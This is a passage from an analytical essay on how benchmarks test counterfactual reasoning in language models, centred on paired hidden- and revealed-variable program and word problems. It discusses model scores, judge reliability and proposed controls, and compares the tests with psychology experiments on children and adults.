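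Some published usage supports this definition. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) adopts Wu and colleagues' formula for a changed task as its notation for counterfactual reasoning in general. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) uses "counterfactual" even more loosely. It tests four models on 40 published findings about the effects of real policies and calls this a test of counterfactual reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 96.3% of the answers right and GPT-4.1 got 67.6%. One of the findings is that parents collected their children later after a daycare centre introduced fines for lateness. But a question about whether the fines increased lateness has no false premise. It concerns the average effect of a policy, which belongs to Level 2.

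Vashishtha and colleagues aren't entirely consistent either. Their introduction cites three works to support the claim that counterfactual reasoning is a widely documented weakness of language models. Two of these, IfQA and the paper by Yamin and colleagues, aren't direct evidence about abduction by the standard Vashishtha and colleagues themselves set.

### Which conclusions survive

The conclusion that models do worse under unfamiliar rules doesn't depend on how we define "counterfactual". This is true of both Wu and colleagues' result and the finding about altered databases. Wu and colleagues tested the models of 2023 on tasks that may differ in difficulty, and the altered-database study is better designed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar drop for a small 7-billion-parameter model, from 74.80% to 41.20%, when a problem's rules contradicted what the model had learned.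 The paper concludes that models recite instead of reasoning, but a drop of this size could also come from a mixture of the two.

A low score on these tests is a reason to expect failure on questions that are counterfactual in the strict sense, which need abduction, but a high score is no reason to expect success. Once a model has inferred the hidden condition of a case, it still has to change something and work out the result. A model that can't add in base 9 when the question states the base is unlikely to manage when it also has to discover the base. Vashishtha and colleagues can therefore fairly cite Yamin and colleagues as indirect evidence of failure on questions that need abduction.

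This also limits the complaint that such tests overestimate models. The complaint is fair when scores are high, but Wu and colleagues reported low scores.

The claim that models get worse as they move up Pearl's ladder holds up least well. Li and colleagues found that models' accuracy falls from one set of questions to the next, and that people's accuracy falls much less. But their Level 2 and Level 3 questions differ in whether the premise contradicts the passage, not in whether the reader has to infer a hidden variable. The fall from 84.69% to 77.49% therefore measures how much less accurate Gemini 3 Pro is when reasoning against a text than when reasoning from it.

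## Paired tasks that hide or reveal the same variable

Li and colleagues' questions do not measure abduction on its own. To do that, Vashishtha and colleagues ask each question about a short computer program in two versions. The hidden version withholds the value of a variable, and the revealed version states it. The hidden-revealed gap is a model's accuracy on the revealed version minus its accuracy on the hidden version, so it measures how much accuracy the model loses when it isn't told the value. Researchers disagree about whether the gap reflects a separate ability or only a longer calculation.

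### Building a pair

Each program takes an input x and a hidden number r. In one of the paper's examples, r is a random whole number from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose r is 4 and running the program with x = 20 gives 24. In the hidden version, the model sees the program, is told that x = 20 produced 24, and is asked what the output could have been if x had been 10 and everything else had stayed the same. The revealed version differs only in stating that r = 4, both in the report of the run and in the question.

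In the hidden version, a model has to work backwards from the output, 24, to find r. With x = 20, values of r from 2 to 4 give outputs of 22 to 24, and values from 5 to 8 give 100 to 160, so r must be 4. Setting x to 10 makes the program take its other branch, which returns 4 − 10 = −6. In the revealed version, the model can go straight to that subtraction.

With the plant that grew 5 centimetres, we could skip the hidden variable by adding 2 to the observed growth. That doesn't work here, because the observed run and the imagined run go through different branches.

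The prompts tell the model to reason about the code without running it. A model that could run Python could try every r in a loop, so the test would mostly measure whether it did.

A test that reused one program with new numbers would reward familiarity with that program. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet draft templates with gaps for whole blocks of code, along with blocks to fill them, and checked the results by hand. Other gaps take single operators and numbers. A filter then removes near-duplicate programs by comparing the order of their steps and how many if-statements, assignments and operators they contain.

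The templates are filled in mechanically, so some of the code is odd. One program checks whether x is below 3 or at least 9 and, if neither is true, checks again whether x is at least 9, so the branch after the second check can never run. More seriously, each evaluation set comes from only three or four templates. Many of its several hundred questions are therefore similar, and one awkward template can affect a large share of a score.

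### When several hidden values fit

In the example above, the output reveals r exactly. To imitate cases where the evidence only narrows the possibilities, Vashishtha and colleagues made the programs in their training family return their result mod m, which is the remainder after dividing by some number m. Different values of r can leave the same remainder.

Take the program f(x, r) = x·r mod 6, where r is a whole number from 2 to 8. Somebody ran it with x = 4 and got 2. What would the output have been with x = 2? The table gives the output for every possible r.

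| r | Output if x = 4 | Output if x = 2 | Output if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The abduction step keeps the rows where x = 4 gives 2, so r is 2, 5 or 8. The action step changes x to 2. In the prediction step, all three remaining rows give 4, so the output would certainly have been 4, even though we don't know which value r has.

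Someone who ignores the observed run has to keep all seven rows and can only say the output would have been 0, 2 or 4. If every r is equally likely, the chance of a 4 is 3/7, and taking the observed run into account raises it to 1.

If the question is what the output would have been with x = 1, the three remaining values of r give 2, 5 and 2, so 2 and 5 are both correct answers. If the revealed version states that r = 5, only 5 is correct. The hidden version can therefore require a complete list of answers where the revealed version requires a single number.

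Pearl's formula would also give the probabilities of the two answers. If all values of r were equally likely at first, 2 has a probability of 2/3, because two of the three remaining values produce it, and 5 has a probability of 1/3. Vashishtha and colleagues ask only what the output "could" have been, so their test covers the part of abduction that rules out hidden values but not assigning probabilities to those that remain.

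A model can sometimes get a hidden question right with little or no abduction. Suppose it finds that r = 2 fits the observed run and doesn't check other values. It will correctly answer 4 for x = 2, but will miss the 5 for x = 1. With x = 3, the observed run makes no difference, since the possible outputs are 0 and 3 with or without it.

### Scoring a list of answers

Vashishtha and colleagues score the model's list against the full set of valid answers in two ways. Exact match gives credit only if the two sets are identical. F1 gives credit for partial overlap and equals twice the number of valid answers the model listed, divided by the sum of the list's length and the total number of valid answers.

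Here is how different answers would score on the question about x = 1, for which the valid answers are 2 and 5.

| Model's answer | How a model might get there | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | Finds every r that fits | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Stops at the first r that fits | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Ignores the observed run | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Guesses that r = 3 | 0 | 0 |

A model that ignores the observed run also gets an F1 of 1/2 on the question about x = 2, because 4 is one of the three outputs listed. An F1 of about 50% is therefore weak evidence of abduction, and exact match is a safer measure.

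The valid answers can also depend on the range of r. In our example the range doesn't matter, because any whole number that fits the observed run also gives 4 when x is 2. But the paper's sample question with a long if-else program doesn't state the range of r, and the program begins by testing whether r is above 9. A model might lose credit for listing an output that only an r outside the question-writers' intended range would produce.

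### The four program families

The evaluation uses four families of programs, with about 500 questions in each. The if_else programs are the simplest and have at most one level of nesting, meaning one if-statement inside another. The if_else-long programs have more statements and deeper nesting.

The paper's sample while program keeps two totals, both starting at 0, and runs a loop x times. On pass i, counting from 0, it adds r + i to the first total and 2i to the second. If the first total is then larger than the second, the program subtracts 5 from the first. At the end it adds the totals, divides by 5 and rounds down. The question gives 36 as the output for x = 10 and asks for the output for x = 8.

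After ten passes, the second total is always 90, so an output of 36 requires a first total between 90 and 94. The first total equals 10r + 45 minus 5 for each subtraction, which makes it a multiple of 5, so it must be 90. There can be at most ten subtractions, which limits r to values from 5 to 9. Running the loop with these values gives outputs of 34, 34, 35, 35 and 36, so r is 9. With r = 9 and x = 8, the totals are 60 and 56, and 116 divided by 5 rounds down to 23.

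In the revealed version, a model only has to run the loop for eight passes with r = 9. The hidden version takes fifty passes to test the five candidates, plus the reasoning that narrows r to those five. If the observed output had been 35, r = 7 and r = 8 would both have fitted, and the valid answers would have been 22 and 21.

The multi_r programs have some simple loops and three hidden numbers, r₁, r₂ and r₃, so a model now has to reason about three unknowns from one observed output. Suppose a program returns x·r₁ + r₂·r₃, each hidden number is a whole number from 2 to 8, and x = 2 produced 20. Then r₂·r₃ must equal 20 − 2r₁, and for every r₁ from 2 to 8, some r₂ and r₃ in the range satisfy this. With x = 3 the output is 20 + r₁, so any whole number from 22 to 28 is a valid answer, and a model has to list all seven for an exact match.

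### Word problems with a hidden cost

Vashishtha and colleagues also built pairs in ordinary language, modelled on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, such as counts, prices and fees, and the rules for combining them. The story leaves out one quantity, which may be a flat fee, a fee per item, or an unknown number of extra items at a known price.

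In one example, Ravi is ordering catering trays for an office lunch. Each tray costs $68, with 14% off before fees, plus an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total. How much would 11 trays have cost?

After the discount, a tray costs 0.86 × $68 = $58.48, so six trays cost $350.88. The remaining $3.00 covers six service fees, so each fee is $0.50. Eleven trays at $58.48 cost $643.28, and the fees add $5.50, for a total of $648.78. The revealed version states the $0.50 fee and changes nothing else. Given neither the fee nor the six-tray total, a solver could only conclude that 11 trays cost $643.28 plus 11 times the unknown fee.

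Vashishtha and colleagues check that the hidden quantity matters by varying its value, and they generate a new problem if the final answer stays the same. The catering problem passes because a different fee gives a different total, but we can solve it without working out the fee. Every cost in the problem rises in proportion to the number of trays, so we can divide $353.88 by 6 to get $58.98 a tray and multiply by 11 to get $648.78, without using the price or the discount.

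Such a calculation still uses the observed case to find a hidden quantity, the full cost of a tray, but it takes only one division. A model that solves the problem this way does the same work in both versions, so it should do equally well on them. The method fails if the fee is a flat $3.00 per order. Eleven trays would then cost $646.28, but scaling up the six-tray total would still give $648.78.

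### How existing models scored

Vashishtha and colleagues asked each model every question three times and averaged the results. The table gives the exact-match percentage on the hidden versions of the programs, with F1 in brackets. The last three models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | if_else | if_else-long | multi_r | while |
|---|---|---|---|---|
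| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 (19.3) | 12.8 (26.5) | 7.4 (9.5) | 0.8 (1.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 (38.8) | 28.2 (54.9) | 17.9 (21.6) | 3.3 (7.3) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2 (42.9) | 29.9 (63.3) | 34.8 (40.1) | 6.2 (11.2) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 (47.0) | 32.8 (65.0) | 37.0 (42.3) | 9.0 (13.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0 (50.0) | 28.7 (62.8) | 36.4 (41.8) | 4.0 (12.0) |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 (50.6) | 32.9 (62.6) | 41.7 (44.8) | 4.4 (10.5) |
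| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 (79.1) | 59.0 (81.3) | 58.8 (63.5) | 46.9 (53.0) |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9 (73.5) | 73.0 (85.1) | 41.3 (44.7) | 58.5 (63.2) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 (86.0) | 77.9 (89.7) | 47.9 (57.1) | 63.1 (69.7) |
| o4-mini | 76.2 (91.1) | 90.2 (95.9) | 42.3 (51.9) | 74.4 (84.6) |

Vashishtha and colleagues found that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on the revealed versions. The other models showed the sharpest contrast on programs with while loops. Most of them scored below 10% on the hidden versions, except Claude 4 Sonnet at 46.9%. On the revealed versions they could reach more than 70%, so they could follow the loops when they had all the numbers.

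Vashishtha and colleagues also write that reasoning models got less than half of the hidden questions right. Their scores support this only for multi_r. On the other three families, o4-mini got between 74.4% and 90.2% exactly right, and the other two reasoning models always scored above half. Even on multi_r, o4-mini's F1 was 51.9%.

The abstract reports a drop of 25–40% for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but the drop varied widely by task. If "nearly perfect" means close to 100%, o4-mini's drop was about 10 points on if_else-long, about 25 on if_else and while, and nearly 60 on multi_r. So o4-mini could usually infer one hidden number but had far more trouble with three.

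Every model in the table except Claude 4 Sonnet did better on the longer programs (if_else-long) than on if_else, often by more than ten points. Difficulty in the hidden version may depend more on how many values of r fit, and how many answers the model has to list, than on program length.

The F1 scores support this. On if_else, GPT-4o's F1 was 50.6% but its exact match was 25.6%, so it often listed some valid outputs while missing others or adding wrong ones. On multi_r, the two scores were 44.8% and 41.7%, so GPT-4o nearly always got either all of the answer right or none of it, as we would expect if most of these questions had a single valid answer.

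Reasoning made more difference than size. Going from 32 to 72 billion parameters added about three points in each family for the Qwen2.5 models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, scored 63.1% on while programs, compared with 6.2% for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

The results for the word problems include both versions, so we can compute the gap directly.

| Model | Revealed (%) | Hidden (%) | Gap (points) |
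|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.4 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 39.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.5 | 73.1 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.7 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.1 | 82.2 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 | 24.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.3 | 60.7 | 14.6 |

All eight models did worse when they had to infer the missing quantity. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B scored about the same when the quantity was revealed, but when it was hidden, GPT-4o lost 24.5 points, the largest drop of the eight, and Llama-3.3-70B lost 12.9. Testing only the revealed version would have missed this difference.

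The gap is hard to interpret without the scores behind it. The smallest Qwen model has a gap of only 9.4 points, but it solved just 18.4% of the revealed problems, and its accuracy fell by about half when the quantity was hidden. The 72-billion-parameter model has the smallest gap, partly because it did worse than the 32-billion-parameter model on the revealed problems, while the two tied on the hidden ones.

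The ranking of models also changed between code and word problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B beat GPT-4o on the hidden versions of all four program families but did worse on the word problems. It also trailed Qwen2.5-32B on the word problems, by 13.2 points on the revealed version and 12.4 on the hidden one. Because the two gaps are similar, its weakness on word problems has little to do with inferring the missing quantity.

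### Newer models and similar tests

Vashishtha and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for these or similar pairs on a model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap persists in current models. The high scores of o4-mini on three of the four families suggest that newer reasoning models would handle most of these programs easily, and that multi_r would be the most informative family to rerun.

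Several recent tests resemble these pairs but don't hide a variable's value in one version and reveal it in the other. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2026, but their open-ended questions contain no hidden number to state or withhold. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask interventional and counterfactual questions about fully specified causal models, but they use different questions at each level instead of two versions of the same question.

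Vashishtha and colleagues always print the program, but *ReplaySCM* (2026) hides the causal model. Its 1,300 problems describe the results of interventions on a system of true-or-false variables, and a language model has to write rules that reproduce those results and predict new ones. Leading models often identified some of the causes correctly but struggled to produce a fully working set of rules, especially when the problem withheld the order of the variables or which of them had no causes within the system. They did much better when the problem supplied one valid set of rules and asked for a different one, so the benchmark does include a kind of hidden-revealed contrast.

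*The Path Not Taken* (2026) also has models reason backwards through programs, and calls this counterfactual reasoning. The model sees a program, an input and a desired behaviour, and has to change the input to produce that behaviour. With our program x·r mod 6 and a known r of 5, the task might be to find an x that makes the output 0, such as 6. Finding x from a desired output takes much the same algebra as finding r from an observed one. But the model is choosing a new input, and doesn't have to discover a hidden fact about a past run and then hold it fixed.

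The closest successor is the training framework in *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026). A language model writes structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time, which allows much larger systems than fixed templates do. Each system comes with interventional, counterfactual, deduction and abduction questions. Deduction questions give the hidden variables and ask for the rest, while abduction questions ask only for the hidden variables.

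Asking about abduction separately would help explain a wrong answer to a hidden question. In our example, a model that answers 0 for x = 2 may have failed to find that r is 2, 5 or 8, or may have found this and then multiplied wrongly. The hidden-revealed pair can't distinguish these mistakes in a single answer. Astorga and colleagues also require a model to predict every variable the system explains, so that a lucky guess about one value doesn't count as correct.

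## Whether the gap shows a separate ability or a harder calculation

A model that does worse when r is hidden may lack an ability that counterfactual questions require, or it may just make more errors because the problem takes more arithmetic. The second explanation fits a third view of counterfactuals, which treats abduction as ordinary inference run backwards.

### Abduction as backward inference

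The abduction step is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(u | e) = P(e | u) · P(u) / P(e)

The formula doesn't mention interventions or hypothetical worlds. In a structural causal model the hidden variables determine everything else, so P(e | u) is 1 if the values u reproduce the evidence and 0 if they don't. We can carry out the step by running the model forwards with every possible u, discarding those that don't produce e, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. That is how we found that r was 2, 5 or 8 in the program x·r mod 6.

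We can rewrite a whole counterfactual question in the same way. The gardener's plant follows Y = 2X + U and grew 5 centimetres on one dose. We add a second equation, Y′ = 2 × 2 + U, for its growth with two doses, and ask for Y′ given that X = 1 and Y = 5. A pupil could solve this pair of equations and get 7 without having heard of counterfactuals. The general version of this method is the twin network, a causal graph that has one copy of each variable for the actual case and another for the hypothetical case, except for the hidden variables, which the two cases share.

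Lu and colleagues generate the answers to their test questions with a solver that turns a question from any level of the ladder into an ordinary probability calculation, altering the causal graph first if the question requires it. They argue that because the prompt contains the full causal model, the levels differ only in the kind and amount of reasoning, and that association is usually harder than intervention by this measure. An associational question gives the value of one variable, and the answerer has to work back from it to its causes. Intervention removes that step by cutting the variable off from its causes.

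In the dice game, suppose the announcer honestly reports a sum of 8. Five combinations add up to 8 and only one of them is a double, so the chance that the difference is 0 is 1/5. If somebody forces the announcer to say 8, we learn nothing about the dice, and the chance is the usual 1/6. The first case, the Level 1 question, takes an extra step because we have to update the probabilities of the dice using the report.

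If the gardener hands out doses at random, however, we learn nothing about a plant's soil from its dose, so the associational question takes no more work than the interventional one. Lu and colleagues also point out that the usual order would return if their interventional questions came with an observation, because the answerer would have to infer backwards as well as alter the graph. On this view, a question's difficulty depends on how much backward inference it takes, whatever its level.

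Calling abduction backward inference explains how to find U, but not why we should use the same U in both plant equations. Someone who took the question to be about a new plant would have written Y′ = 2 × 2 + U′, with a separate U′, and answered 4 without any arithmetic mistake. If counterfactual questions do need a separate ability, it probably lies in deciding whether to keep the same U.

Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters gave some wrong answers because they treated a counterfactual question as an interventional or associational one. Other wrong answers came from dropped terms, false assumptions of independence or copying errors. In the reasoning Lu and colleagues read, no model tried to build a twin network. Adding a hint about using one to the prompt made little difference to accuracy.

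The calculations were probably also too hard for the models, because the hint should have helped more if they had lacked only the idea. The counterfactual questions involve up to 30 variables, compared with 10 at the other levels, and an answer counts as correct only if it is within 0.01 of the right distribution.

### How arithmetic alone can produce a gap

Suppose a model gets 95% of revealed questions right and can recover the hidden value r from the observed run 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of hidden questions right. The gap of 28.5 points is similar to the drops that Vashishtha and colleagues report for strong models, although this model has no special trouble with counterfactuals. If a wrong r led to the right answer by luck a quarter of the time, the model would score about 74% on the hidden version.

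Recovering hidden values can be much harder than using them. For example, suppose a program returns (x + r₁) × (r₁ + r₂ × r₃), where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are hidden whole numbers from 1 to 20. This is a simplified version of one of the paper's multi_r examples. Running it with x = 16 gave 3640. What would it have returned with x = 18?

If we know that the hidden numbers are 10, 10 and 13, a few additions and multiplications give the answer, 28 × 140 = 3920. If we don't, we have to search the factors of 3640. The first bracket must be between 17 and 36, which leaves 20, 26, 28 and 35, so r₁ is 4, 10, 12 or 19. Then r₂ × r₃ would have to be 178, 130, 118 or 85, respectively. Only 130 and 85 are products of two numbers no greater than 20, so the valid answers are 3920 and 37 × 104 = 3848.

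Small errors also add up over a long calculation. The sample while program in the previous section takes 8 passes of the loop when r is known and 58 when it is hidden. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each pass right, and any error makes the final answer wrong. A model that scores 70% on the revealed version then gets about 95.6% of passes right and would score only about 7.5% on the hidden version. A model that gets 99.5% of passes right would score about 96% on the revealed version and 75% on the hidden one.

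These figures are close to the real scores on hidden while programs, which were below 10% for most of the models without long reasoning and 74.4% for o4-mini. The match is partly luck, since other programs have loops of other lengths, and an error made while testing a wrong value of r often doesn't affect the answer. Still, the collapse on while programs, the paper's most dramatic result, is about what we would expect from models that understand the question and sometimes miscalculate.

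We could check this by asking a revealed question that is equally long, such as one with x = 58. If a model did as badly on it as on the hidden version, length would explain the gap. The amount a model writes could also help match questions for difficulty. Arthur (2026), *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that reasoning models wrote more on the questions that people took longer to answer. The task was to choose which of two explanations better fits a short story, which is abduction in the philosophers' sense.

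Exact-match scoring can widen the gap too, because a model that has a 90% chance of finding each of two valid answers will find both only 81% of the time. The required format in both versions shows three answers in a box, even when only one is correct, so the prompts don't make clear how many answers there are. This evidently didn't confuse the reasoning models on the revealed version, but it may have encouraged weaker models to list extra answers.

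### What the reasoning traces show

Vashishtha and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' written reasoning and described three typical failures. Some models tried every value of r. Some assumed a value, such as r = 3, because the problem seemed too complex otherwise. Others split the problem into more and more cases and kept repeating the same reasoning.

They then had o4-mini score each solution from 1 to 5 on planning and on execution. Planning means going through abduction, intervention and prediction in order, and execution means doing the arithmetic and simulating the code correctly.

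The Qwen2.5 models' execution scores rose with size in all four program families, but their planning scores did not. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on planning than the 32-billion one in three of the four families, and higher than the 72-billion one on if_else-long and while. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that making models bigger improves their calculation but not their abduction. This is the paper's best evidence that abduction is a separate ability, since the two skills would probably improve together if they were one.

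The problem is that the planning score depends on the method used. Under the scoring instructions, a solution gets a 5 if it sets up an equation from the observed run, solves it for the hidden number r and then runs the program forwards. It gets a 3 if it shows an understanding of this plan but falls back on listing values of r, and a 1 if it starts by listing them without using the observed run to determine r "smartly".

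But listing the values and keeping the ones that fit is a valid way to do abduction, and it follows Bayes' rule. If r runs from 2 to 8, this takes seven short calculations and can't miss a solution. Algebra also works, since 4r leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 6 only if r leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, but someone who solves the equation can easily stop at r = 2 and overlook 5 and 8. In one of the paper's own failure examples, the model tries r = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the output matches the observed 120, so it is using the evidence.

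Listing takes many steps if the program has a long loop, and a model that doesn't know the range of r can't tell when to stop. Both are problems of calculation, so they fit the third view at least as well as the idea that the model lacks an ability.

The accuracy figures are also evidence against treating the planning score as a measure of abduction. On both `while` and `if_else-long`, the 72-billion-parameter model got more hidden questions exactly right than the 7-billion one, despite its lower planning score. Vashishtha and colleagues explain that larger models gain accuracy in ways that don't follow the standard strategy, but if one of those ways is testing every r, that is also abduction.

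Unlike the planning scores, the word problem scores suggest that abduction improves with model size. Dividing each model's hidden score by its revealed score gives a rough estimate of how often it recovers the missing quantity, again assuming independent errors. For the Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, the estimates are 49%, 55%, 65%, 83% and 92%. These estimates are imperfect because a model can solve some of the problems by scaling up the total, and because the two versions share some steps. They still cast doubt on the claim that size does not improve abduction.

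The judge, o4-mini, may also be unreliable. When tested on the hidden multi_r questions itself, it got only 42.3% exactly right, so it may miss some mistakes in other models' solutions. Lu and colleagues also used o4-mini to detect errors in probability and causal reasoning, and the paper's first author agreed with 25 of the 30 verdicts they checked. Detecting an error is simpler than rating a plan from 1 to 5.

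### Controls that would separate the explanations

A better approach is to change the questions so that a model with a particular weakness gives a recognisable pattern of answers. The program x·r mod 6, with r from 2 to 8, illustrates this. The last column of the table lists the answers that would be possible if the observed run were ignored.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer ignoring the run |
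|---|---|---|
| x = 4 gave 2. What could r be? | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| x = 4 gave 2. What if x had been 2? | 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| x = 4 gave 4. What if x had been 2? | 2 | 0, 2, 4 |
| x = 4 gave 0. What if x had been 2? | 0 | 0, 2, 4 |
| x = 6 gave 0. What if x had been 2? | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| x = 4 gave 2. What if x had been 3? | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

The first question asks only for r. Suppose a model answers 70% of these questions and 95% of the revealed ones correctly. If it scores about 66% on the hidden version, the two steps account for the whole gap. If it scores 40%, it often finds r when asked to but fails to look for it, or to use it, when the question is a counterfactual. That would be good evidence for a separate ability. Vashishtha and colleagues did not include questions that ask only for r. CauSim, the training framework of Astorga and colleagues, does, but nobody appears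 to have used them to break down a hidden-revealed gap.

The next three questions differ only in the observed output, and each has a different answer. A model that ignores the observation will answer all three alike and get at most one right. Giving credit only when all three are right would make success by guessing rare, since a model that picks 0, 2 or 4 at random each time would succeed on average once in 27 attempts. This control tests whether the observation affects the model's answer at all, which a single question can't show.

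Vashishtha and colleagues ran a related check on their word problems, varying the hidden quantity and replacing any problem whose answer stayed the same. This ensures that the answer depends on the hidden quantity, but they didn't test the models on the variants as a set.

In the fifth question, the observed run carries no information, because 6r is always a multiple of 6. The correct answer therefore lists all three possible outputs, while a model that tends to settle on a single r will list only one. The question also separates listing outcomes from inferring r, which the hidden version combines. A model that fails here has trouble listing outcomes, because there is nothing to infer about r. If it succeeds here but fails when the run is informative, the inference is the likelier problem. The revealed version also includes an observed run that adds nothing, since the question states r, so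 merely having to read about an extra run does not cause the gap. Nobody appears to have tried the hidden version with an uninformative run.

A test should leave out the last question, or at least score it separately, because a model that skips abduction gets full marks on it. The check on the word problems would not catch this, because the hidden number does affect the answer here (r = 2 gives 0 and r = 5 gives 3), even though the observed run does not. This distinction has no effect in the catering problem, where the observed total determines the fee, but it matters when several values fit the observation, as they can in the programs.

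The question would be worth keeping if it asked for probabilities. Before the observation, four of the seven values of r give 0, so the probability of 0 is 4/7. After the observation, two of the three remaining values give 0, so the probability rises to 2/3.

Lu and colleagues ask for probabilities and ran a control of this type. In many of their questions, the observation and intervention did not change the rounded answer, so a model could be right without reasoning about them. They removed these questions from their main analysis and reported the full results in an appendix. Isolating abduction would also require removing questions whose counterfactual and interventional answers are the same, since a model could answer those correctly by using the intervention and ignoring the observation.

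### The same problem in experiments on people

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with children, who can answer many "what if" questions from general knowledge. In one experiment, children watched a puppet called Carol leave dirty footprints on a clean floor. When an experimenter asked whether the floor would be clean if Carol had taken her shoes off, 75% of 3-year-olds and 87% of 4-year-olds said yes. Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner (2014), in *Basic Conditional Reasoning*, point out that a child can give this answer from the general rule that people without dirty shoes don't dirty floors. As with the question about x = 3, the child doesn't need to consider what happened.

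In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Rafetseder, Cristi-Vargas and Perner (2010) used stories in which the general rule and the facts of the case lead to different answers. Leahy and colleagues describe one about a girl and her older brother, who each have a bedroom. Their mother puts sweets either on a low shelf, which both can reach, or on a high shelf, which only the boy can reach. Whoever finds sweets within reach takes them to their own room.

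The children in the study were about 3 to 6 years old. In one version, the mother had just put sweets on the high shelf, and the experimenter asked where they would be if the girl came looking. Most of the children correctly said on the shelf. In another version, the boy came and took the sweets to his room, and the experimenter asked where they would be if the girl had come instead. The correct answer was still the shelf, but the children got it wrong 94% of the time. In 39 of the 66 wrong answers, they said the girl's room.

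The two questions need the same facts and the same rule, so a harder calculation is not a good explanation for the difference. Leahy and colleagues argue that young children "reset" the story when a question contradicts something in it. They keep its permanent features, such as the girl's height and her habit of taking sweets to her room, and drop temporary ones, such as which shelf the sweets were on this time. In Pearl's terms, the children answer the interventional question, because they use P(u), the probabilities before anything happened, instead of P(u | e).

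Older children did better on a simpler story of this type. Marie gets soaked in the rain on the way to the swimming pool, and then jumps in. Would she be wet or dry if it hadn't rained? About 18% of 5-year-olds gave the adult answer, "wet", compared with about half of 10-year-olds and 88% of 12-year-olds.

The wording of the test questions may have made children look less able than they are. Rose, Zhang and colleagues, in *Probing counterfactual thinking without counterfactual language*, note that sentences such as "if the girl had come" use grammar that children learn late. They avoided this grammar by telling a story in which Granny drops two things, two friends catch them, and Granny has only one thank-you sticker to give. They then asked children who should get the sticker. A good answer depends on which fall would have been worse, but children can give it without hearing or using a counterfactual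 sentence.

The study's three experiments each removed a way of succeeding without counterfactual thinking. In the first, Granny dropped two different objects, such as an egg and a basketball, and children did better than chance from about 3.95 years. But they might have preferred one of the objects. In the second, Granny dropped two identical objects, for instance one basketball above a carton of eggs and another above the bare floor, and the age rose to 4.71. Since children could see what was underneath, they might have worked out in advance what would happen. In the third, children saw what was underneath only after the friends had caught the objects, and the age rose to 5.02.

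Each control raised the apparent age of success slightly, as we would expect if some younger children had been using the easier methods. These ages are probably too low for children in general, because Rose and colleagues excluded children who failed a warm-up question, including 82 in the first experiment.

Adults can tell the two kinds of question apart. In *What would have happened?*, Gerstenberg (2022) showed people video clips in which billiard ball A interacts with ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. A block in front of the gate sometimes moves during the clip. One group judged whether B would go through if A weren't there, without knowing whether the block would move. The other group saw the whole clip and judged whether B would have gone through if A hadn't been there.

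The hypothetical group had 50 people and the counterfactual group had 60, and both answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The counterfactual group's ratings were about 57 points higher when the gate ended up open than when it ended up blocked, while the block's starting position changed their ratings by only about 6 points. For the hypothetical group, the starting position changed ratings by about 19 points, and the final position had no clear effect.

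Another 67 people judged whether A had caused the outcome. Across the eight clips, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with the counterfactual judgements and only 0.24 with the hypothetical ones. The people making counterfactual and hypothetical judgements all had to imagine B rolling without A, so the mental simulation was about equally hard, but only those making counterfactual judgements knew where the block ended up.

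Rose and colleagues accept that the two kinds of thinking give the same result if we know everything in advance. The two differ only when what happens settles something uncertain. Vashishtha and colleagues also say that a counterfactual question reduces to an interventional one when everything is known in advance.

However, the experiments on people did not test one part of abduction, which is working out a hidden fact from its effects. The children saw which shelf the sweets were on, and the adults saw the block move, so they only had to carry a known fact over into the imagined case. The hidden version of a program question requires both skills, while the revealed version requires neither because it states r and tells the model to keep it unchanged.

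An intermediate version would state r in the report of the observed run but not in the question. For example, the prompt could say that the program returned 24 when x was 20 and r was 4, and then ask what it would have returned if x had been 10. A model that did worse on this version than on the revealed one would be making the same mistake as the children with the sweets, and extra arithmetic could not explain the difference.

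## What scores on formal causal benchmarks show

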